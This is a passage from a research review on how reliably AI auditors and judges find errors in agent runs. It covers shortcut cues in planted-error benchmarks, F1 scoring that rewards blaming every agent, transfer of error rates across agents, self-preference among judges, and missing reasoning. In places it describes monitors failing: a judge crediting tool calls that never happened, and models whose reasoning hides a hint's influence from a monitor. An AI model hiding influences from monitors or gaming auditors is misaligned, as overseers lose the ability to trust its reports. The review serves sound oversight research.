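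A step's position is also a cue in some systems. Always naming the last step gives the right answer in 52.1% of smolagents runs and 78.8% of runs by MathChat, a mathematics system. In SearchAuditBench, where the agents made their own mistakes, always naming the final answer finds the critical step in only 16.9% of runs.

### Training an auditor on the wrong signal

ALFAgent's runs contain another cue to the error's location. In 310 of the 311, the agent's written reasoning stops at the planted error, because the steps recorded after the agent resumed contain none. An auditor that always named the last step with reasoning would therefore be right 99.7% of the time. To test whether auditors use this cue, Xu and Gao left the error in place and filled the empty reasoning fields after it with plausible reasoning about the task.

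They tested ordinary models and two small Qwen models they had trained on the benchmark's labels. The table shows how often each auditor found the right step. Each trained model has two figures because they trained it twice.

| Auditor | Original runs | Reasoning continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
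| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |

On the original runs, the trained models scored 41 points higher than GPT-4.1. With the added reasoning, their scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while the untrained models lost at most 9. The smallest model went from almost useless to almost perfect and back, although the errors it was supposed to find had not changed.

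Two results suggest that the new text did not simply distract the auditors. It lowered the score of the word classifier, which can't detect where the reasoning stops, by only 9 points. And when Xu and Gao added a generic sentence to the steps before the error, leaving the end of the reasoning in place, the scores of the trained models they tested did not drop.

In each trained model, at most 8.4% of the answers at the old end of the reasoning moved to the new end. The rest of the lost answers went to other steps after the error. Checking only whether answers followed the cue would have missed the problem, so Xu and Gao also measure the loss of accuracy.

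Xu and Gao used separate tasks for training and testing, but that doesn't prevent this kind of learning, because the planting method leaves the same cue in both sets. The same concern applies to *ReCast*, which trained one version of its auditor on 5,006 of Who&When Pro's text runs and tested it on the other 1,251. The auditor uses a language model's internal activations, which could encode differences in wording as well as evidence of a mistake. Its results on natural failures are better evidence that it can detect errors.

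### Planted and natural failures

AFTraj-2K allows a direct comparison of planted and natural failures. Its builders planted some errors by rewriting a step and others by restarting the agents from a corrupted point, so that the mistake could have real consequences. They discarded any run in which the agents recovered. The test set has 163 failed runs, 108 with planted errors and 55 with natural ones. An auditor reads each run turn by turn, and Xu and Gao count it as right if the first turn it flags is the faulty one.

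The table shows the accuracy of five methods. The word classifier uses only the current turn. The activation classifier uses Qwen3-8B's internal activations after the model has processed every turn so far. The last column shows what each method would score if half of the failures were natural.

| Method | Planted | Natural | Actual mix | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% | 42.9% |
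| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% | 51.3% |
| Activation classifier | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.0% | 58.2% | 44.8% | 48.1% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 were each right on 82 runs, but only 36 of those runs were the same. GPT-4.1 found the error in 30 of the 55 natural failures, and the classifier found it in 11. The classifier found more of the planted errors, so the two tie only because two thirds of the failures in the test are planted. The first-place activation classifier also leads second-place DeepSeek V4 Pro only if more than 63.0% of the failures are planted, and the actual share is 66.3%.

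Natural failures may still contain cues, despite the classifier's 20.0%. Its training data contained almost twice as many planted failures as natural ones. All the coding failures in the test are also planted, so the type of task may explain part of the gap. Xu and Gao therefore trained separate classifiers for planted and natural failures, using 468 runs from AFTraj-2K's "agentic" category, which is the closest to web research. Many of its runs answer questions from GAIA and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, and one agent passes web searches to another. The separate classifiers only had to pick the most suspicious turn.

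On planted errors, a classifier that read the words of a turn was right 64.2% of the time, while one that saw only the turn's structure, such as its length, its position and which agent produced it, was right 44.6% of the time. On natural errors, the word classifier was right 58.1% of the time and the structure classifier 63.1%. Reading the words improved accuracy only on planted errors, as Xu and Gao point out. But the structure classifier still found almost two thirds of the natural errors, so their labels are predictable too.

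The natural labels are also uncertain because GPT-5.4 both proposed and verified them. GPT-4.1's score of 54.5% therefore measures agreement with a newer model from the same company, and some of GPT-4.1's apparent mistakes may be defensible. Using several models to label failures doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *ReCast*, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 labeled 1,496 natural failures, and all three chose the same step in only 766.

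Xu and Gao's accuracy figures for AFTraj-2K also leave out the 169 sound runs in its test set, so an auditor could flag all of them as faulty without lowering its score in the table. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' own F1 measure does penalize such false alarms.

### Blaming everyone

In Aegis, the shortcut comes from the scoring. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 50.0%, calculated over all the agents in 600 conversations, while a rule that marks every agent as at fault had an F1 of 49.2%. The rule's precision is only 37.8%, but its recall of 70.2% partly makes up for that in the F1. Its recall is below 100% only because some names in the labels differ from those in the conversations.

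If an answer counts only when it names exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and the rule scores 1.5%. Like the rule, the invented auditor that flagged all six steps of the Norvale run benefited from F1.

### Applying these checks to search runs

REFLECT is the obvious place to try the first of Xu and Gao's tests, because it consists of research runs with planted errors written by a language model. A classifier could read each altered step alongside its original, without the rest of the run, and guess which one contains the error. If its accuracy were well above 50% on errors that should require comparison with other steps, such as repeated searches, REFLECT's scores for those errors would need a different interpretation. With only 472 pairs across 17 error types, the results for individual types would be imprecise.

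Neither study shows how well auditors find errors in long research runs. Mohammadi's scripted runs have six steps, and the auditors could compare each step with a written procedure. A research agent has no such procedure, and an auditor may have to search dozens of web pages for the evidence behind one claim. None of Mohammadi's error types involves choosing a poor source over a better one. It is not yet known whether a step checker would still flag every planted error, with no false alarms, in a 65,000-token search log.

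Measuring paired discrimination on search runs also requires error-free parent runs, which are hard to obtain without a script. Wang and colleagues' experts found errors in 36.9% of the runs that ended in a correct answer, so a correct answer does not show that a parent is clean. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of all errors and never raises a false alarm, but 36.9% of the supposedly clean parents contain one error. It would flag about 30% of the parents and 86% of the runs with planted errors. Its paired discrimination would be 0.56 instead of 0.80, even though every flag was correct.

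Comparing the auditor's verdict on the altered step with its verdict on the same step in the parent run would mostly avoid this problem, because errors elsewhere in the run would no longer count against the auditor. The auditor would still have to judge every step without knowing which one had changed, and people would have to check a sample of its other flags to separate false alarms from real errors in the parent run.

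## November 2026: whether an auditor's error rates carry over to other agents

A developer who knows an auditor's error rates can use them to correct the share of runs it flags. As in the calculation for o3's flags, that share f is πS + (1 − π)(1 − C), where π is the true failure rate, S the auditor's sensitivity (recall) and C its specificity. Solving for π gives:

π = (f + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)

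Suppose an auditor flags 30% of an agent's runs, with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8. The agent's estimated failure rate is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2), or 25%. If the auditor also flags 30% of a second agent's runs, with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.9, that agent's estimated failure rate is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1), or 40%. A developer who had measured specificity only on the first agent would conclude that the two were equally reliable.

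The denominator is recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is also what paired discrimination measures when the parent runs are clean. If this difference is zero, as it was for Mohammadi's reply-only auditor on errors that left the reply unchanged, no correction is possible. At 0.4, a one-point error in the flag rate becomes a 2.5-point error in the estimate.

### Why the correction can fail

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examines what happens when a developer measures these error rates once and applies them to every agent. The paper covers judges that decide whether a run succeeded, but the same algebra applies to auditors that flag errors.

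An auditor's error rates can differ between agents even when the agent's identity is hidden from it. Its accuracy may depend on the length of the run, the number of tool calls or the type of question, all of which can vary between agents. Suppose its specificity is 0.95 on short runs and 0.65 on long ones. If half of the sound runs in the calibration sample are short, the developer measures a specificity of 0.80. If five-sixths of an agent's sound runs are short, the auditor's actual specificity for that agent is 0.90, as in the example above.

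Ameur and colleagues prove how large the resulting error is. Let S₀ and C₀ be the rates from the calibration sample, and let Sₐ and Cₐ be the auditor's actual rates on the new agent's runs. As the samples grow, the corrected estimate approaches the true failure rate π plus a bias B:

B = [π(Sₐ − S₀) + (1 − π)(C₀ − Cₐ)] / (S₀ + C₀ − 1)

For the agent with a true failure rate of 40%, the bias is 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.9) / 0.4, or −15 percentage points, so the estimate converges to 25% as the auditor reads more runs. The bias disappears only if the two terms in the numerator are zero or cancel. The estimates put two agents in the wrong order if the difference between their biases is larger than the difference between their true failure rates and has the opposite sign.

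A majority vote over several calls to the same model doesn't reliably help. If an auditor catches 90% of errors in short runs and 40% in long ones, a vote of three independent calls catches 97% and 35%. This widens the gap between short and long runs, which can increase the bias.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the web-agent runs in AgentRewardBench as evidence that this is a practical problem. Three judges recognized 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the runs, but 18% to 48% in the longest third. Correcting each agent's success rate with error rates from the other agents gave results that were off by between −18.6 and +9.7 points. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and they note that it doesn't prove length caused the drop, since long runs may differ from short ones in other ways.

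Long runs can also make a judge too lenient. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer-use tasks, reports that a judge may confirm that the requested output exists but overlook one action that makes the run unacceptable.

### Checking a random sample by hand

Ameur and colleagues recommend that people review a random sample of each agent's runs, where every run has a known chance of being selected. The auditor labels all the runs, and comparing its labels with the human labels on the sample measures its error for that agent.

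In the simplest version, the auditor's flag serves as the prediction for each run. Suppose the auditor flags 300 of an agent's 1,000 runs, and people then review 100 runs chosen at random. The auditor flagged 33 of these, but people find errors in 42. The auditor's rate was 9 points too low on the sample, so adding 9 points to its 30% rate for all 1,000 runs gives an estimate of 39%. This is lower than the 42% from the human labels alone because it corrects for the slightly higher share of flagged runs in the sample. If some kinds of run are more likely to be selected for review, each reviewed run is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a run with a 20% chance counts as five.

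A poor auditor makes this estimate less precise but does not bias it. The technique, called augmented inverse-probability weighting, is established in statistics. Ameur and colleagues' contribution is to combine it with methods for three related problems.

Without a random audit, a developer has to rely on labels from other runs, which may not cover the new agent's behaviour. In one example, nobody had labelled runs like 20% of the new agent's, so the success rate on those runs could be anything from 0% to 100%. The other 80% contributed 44.5 points to the agent's overall success rate, so Ameur and colleagues report a range from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%, while extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, which is outside the range.

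People often look at results as the labels come in and stop when the answer seems clear, but ordinary 95% confidence intervals aren't designed for repeated checks. In 200 simulated audits with a check after every run, these intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of audits. A confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals designed to be valid at every check, did so in 99.5%.

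**Uncertain rankings.** Instead of a single order, the protocol gives each agent the set of ranks that the data allow. In this invented example, rank 1 is the lowest failure rate:

| Agent | Interval for the failure rate | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18–24% | 1–2 |
| B | 22–29% | 1–3 |
| C | 27–35% | 2–3 |
| D | 40–48% | 4 |

Related questions can make these intervals too narrow. In a simulation with eight equally good systems and groups of ten related tasks, treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference 18.8% of the time. Treating each group as a unit reduced this to 3.5%. A research benchmark with several questions on one topic would need the same adjustment.

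### What the simulations leave open

In the main simulation, Ameur and colleagues compared four agents 250 times. Correcting every agent with one pair of error rates never produced the right ranking, and one agent's estimated success rate was off by 24.5 points on average. With random audits, the average error was below 0.3 points for every agent. The simulation made the judge's accuracy depend on the run, so the results show how badly the usual correction can fail but not how often it does. Nobody has yet run the full protocol on real agents with live judges. Ameur and colleagues have planned an experiment on the effect of run length but have not carried it out.

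One alternative to a random audit is to measure the auditor's accuracy separately for each kind of run, but this takes many labels. With 48 combinations of length, task and tool use, 600 labels adequately covered only 21% of the target runs, and 4,800 covered 80%. Another alternative is to use three auditors, which can in principle replace human labels if they make their mistakes independently. That is unlikely if they share a model or training data.

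Instead of those conditions, a random audit needs independent selection, a chance of review for every run, and correct human labels. Confidence sequences also require independently drawn tasks and an agent that doesn't change while working through them.

The number of human labels needed may be a bigger obstacle for research benchmarks. Auditing 12% of the runs worked well in one of the simulations, but on a benchmark with 100 questions that is only twelve runs per agent. With a true failure rate of 40%, a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, a 95% interval would extend more than 20 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 260 reviewed runs per agent, or nearly 200 hours at the 45 minutes per run that TELBench's experts needed. The method therefore suits a company with thousands of logged runs better than a small benchmark.

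### Evidence from other kinds of agent

Most measurements of how error rates vary come from agents that don't do research. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs by phone-operating agents, with human labels for success. The 30 judges tested, which combined six methods with five models, had accuracies between 76.4% and 90.9%.

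Judges with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. With one of the methods, Qwen2.5-VL was 80.1% accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 84.7% accurate. Qwen2.5-VL recognized 98% of the successful runs but also approved about 40% of the failed ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized 79% of the successes and approved about 8% of the failures. A developer who replaces the model behind an auditor therefore has to measure both error rates again, even if the prompt stays the same.

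Wang, Gu and colleagues warn that misjudging even 10% to 15% of runs can substantially change a ranking of agents. But in their own results, all eight judges with error rates in that range produced rankings that correlated with the human ranking at between 0.94 and 0.97. The ranking covers 24 combinations of agent and benchmark, with success rates from 14% to 89%, so many of the gaps are too large for such a judge to reverse, though agents that are close together could still change places. Across all 30 judges, individual agents moved by up to 13 positions.

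In *OmniStepBench*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that an audit rejected scores much more often for models run on the team's own hardware than for commercial models. The 233 tasks are mixed, and the agents can search the web, but the paper gives no separate audit results for search. A Qwen model graded the runs, rules flagged suspicious positive scores, and Claude Opus 4.6 checked whether the logs supported them. Claude rejected 143 scores, 124 for the locally run models (4.6% of their runs) and 19 for the commercial models (0.3%). In 86 cases the local agent had been stuck in a loop, and in another 20 the Qwen judge had counted tool calls that never happened as real.

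The local models fail more often, which gives a judge more chances to award undeserved credit, but their failure rate is not nearly fifteen times as high. A single false-approval rate for all 42 models would be wrong for both groups. The check covered only positive scores that triggered a rule, so the real number of mistakes is probably higher.

Counsel, the dataset of reviewed flags by Pisupati and colleagues, allows a comparison of two customer-support agents. The table counts a flag as right if the reviewers agreed with its location:

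| Auditor | GPT-OSS-20B's runs, right and wrong flags | Qwen3's runs, right and wrong flags |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 195 and 23 | 119 and 38 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 130 and 89 | 115 and 91 |
| Qwen3-235B | 105 and 12 | 77 and 10 |

At high effort, the auditor GPT-OSS-120B made 8.5 correct flags for each wrong one on GPT-OSS-20B's runs, but only 3.1 on Qwen3's. Qwen3 seems to have made fewer errors, which could explain some of the drop, because precision falls when errors are rarer even if the auditor's error rates stay the same. But rarer errors alone would lower the ratio by the same proportion for all three auditors. It fell by 63% for GPT-OSS-120B and by less than 15% for the other two, so GPT-OSS-120B's error rates probably changed as well. The counts are small and leave out missed errors, so a developer couldn't use them to correct either agent's failure rate.

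Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) also used customer-service agents in *PADMÉ*. They instructed an agent to do the same task better or worse, then tested whether 25 models gave the better run a higher score. The models averaged 74.9% accuracy on one agent's runs, 70.5% on another's and 65.1% on the third's, so some agents' runs are harder to judge.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes testing the effect of run length by adding redundant steps to a good run and checking whether a judge prefers the longer version, but it reports no results for this test. Its measurements compare short texts and suggest that language matters too. A small Qwen model chose the better text 83.5% of the time in Hindi and 66.0% in Swahili. If this holds for longer records, an auditor could be less accurate for an agent that reads more pages in languages the auditor handles poorly.

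The closest evidence from deep research comes from the report rankings by Hwang and colleagues. The model consistently rated reports from one product, Elicit, higher than the experts did. Leaving Elicit out raised the correlation between the model's and the experts' rankings of systems from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues had reformatted all the reports, which may have made Elicit's less attractive to readers. The model had access only to reports, so the result doesn't show whether an auditor's accuracy on trajectories also varies by system.

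### Do auditors favour their own family?

Ameur and colleagues' bias formula assumes that an auditor treats two runs with the same relevant features alike, whichever agent produced them. An auditor that favors models from its own family could break this assumption. Zheng and colleagues suspected such a preference in chatbot graders in 2023, but there appears to be no direct test of it on research trajectories.

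Tests on other agents gave different results. Wang, Gu and colleagues measured how often a judge approved its own family's failed phone runs, adjusting for how hard each agent's failures were to detect. The Qwen judge was stricter with its own family by 8.8 percentage points, and the GPT-5-mini judge showed no clear difference. With one of the six methods, GPT-5-mini was 11 points more lenient towards its own runs, but this figure is based on only 56 failures. Pisupati and colleagues found no significant preference in Counsel.

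Studies that use rating scales more often find that judges favour agents from their own model family than studies that ask whether a run failed. Ratings leave more room for subjective judgement, which may explain part of the difference. In *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points more than a GPT judge did on a seven-point scale, although the two judges ranked the agents similarly. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), all four judges significantly favoured complaint-handling agents from their own families. *Caesar* (2026) is the closest of these studies to search because its agents explore the web. Its Gemini and Claude judges both favoured their own families, but they graded final answers rather than trajectories.

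Removing the agent's name from the log probably wouldn't solve the problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested models on medical answers, hiding the name removed only about 8% of the preference, so the rest apparently came from the text itself. The effect could be larger or smaller for trajectories, which contain much more of the agent's writing than a short answer but also contain evidence that can contradict it.

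An auditor may score its own model family higher because it is biased towards that family, or because the family's runs are better or easier to judge. In PADMÉ, GPT-OSS-120B was 9.1 points more accurate when judging its own runs than when judging others, but the average evaluator also did about 7 points better on those runs. The test compares two runs from the same agent, so it can't detect simple leniency, which would raise both scores.

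TELBench has most of what is needed to test whether an auditor misses more of its own model family's errors than other auditors do. It has expert labels, and both its agents and its auditors come from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. The test would compare each auditor's recall and false-alarm rate on spans from each agent. SearchAuditBench largely avoids the issue because its runs come from open-weight models and its main auditors come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

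### When some of the reasoning is missing

Even an impartial auditor will treat agents differently if it receives more of the record for some than for others. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, users see only a summary of the reasoning of models such as o3. The company's open-weight models can return all of their reasoning, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. OpenRouter, which provides access to models from many companies, notes that most of these models return their reasoning but some don't.

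OpenAI's o3 sometimes returned no reasoning summary at all, particularly when a request included tools. A reply about the company's internal findings confirms this in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A research agent's requests nearly always include tools. The reply also mentions improvements for GPT-5, so newer models may omit summaries less often.

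Suppose two agents each make an error in 40% of their runs, but only one agent's logs include its full reasoning. Half of each agent's errors are visible only in the reasoning, like the Norvale agent's trust in the blog at step 3. An auditor that catches 80% of visible errors and raises no false alarms will flag 32% of the runs with full reasoning and 16% of those without it, so the more transparent agent will appear to make errors twice as often. Missing reasoning can also cause false alarms, as it may have done for DeepSeek R1 in FutureSearch's audit.

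How much the reasoning adds depends on the task. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' tests, showing the phone agent's reasoning along with three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.6 points but did not raise Qwen's, probably because the screen usually shows whether the task is done. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined questions with misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answer would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. In another 11.8% of the influenced cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint, so even a monitor that read both could miss the influence.

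Giving the auditor only tool calls, results and answers for every agent can make a comparison fairer. *GroundEval* (2026) does this by scoring only observable actions, which also avoids relying on reasoning that may not be faithful. However, an auditor will then miss errors that appear only in the reasoning. A developer could estimate how many it misses by auditing an open-weight agent twice, with and without its reasoning, and comparing the flags.

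### How good are the human labels?

A random audit corrects the auditor towards the human reviewers' judgments. If the reviewers miss one error in five and never raise a false alarm, a true failure rate of 40% will be estimated as 32%, and reviewing more runs won't help. If they miss more errors in long runs, their labels will make agents that produce long runs look better than they are.

Agreement between reviewers is hard to interpret. Hwang and colleagues found 55.0% agreement among their experts when a tie from one expert and a preference from the other counted as a disagreement. Giving half credit in such cases raises the figure to 82.9%. Agreement also rose when the reports came from three clearly different systems rather than six, some of which were similar in quality, so a high agreement rate may mean only that the comparisons were easy.

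The model's overall scores matched the experts' preferences in 65.0% of comparisons on topics near their fields, but in 57.3% when the experts had written the questions themselves about topics they knew intimately. When the experts reviewed disagreements about whether a passage was relevant, those judging topics near their fields were more likely to defer to the model, while those with deep knowledge more often called the difference a matter of opinion. High agreement between a model and moderately expert reviewers may partly reflect errors that the reviewers also miss.

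Agreement was higher on narrower questions. When Hwang and colleagues had experts and the model judge the same claims, the two agreed on 69% of judgments about whether a claim was fully supported and 75% of judgments about whether a citation was relevant. The model was usually more lenient. Reviewers in a random audit should probably answer questions like these, because checking whether a page supports a claim is closer to what a trajectory auditor does than choosing a favourite report. Two reviewers should label some of the runs independently.
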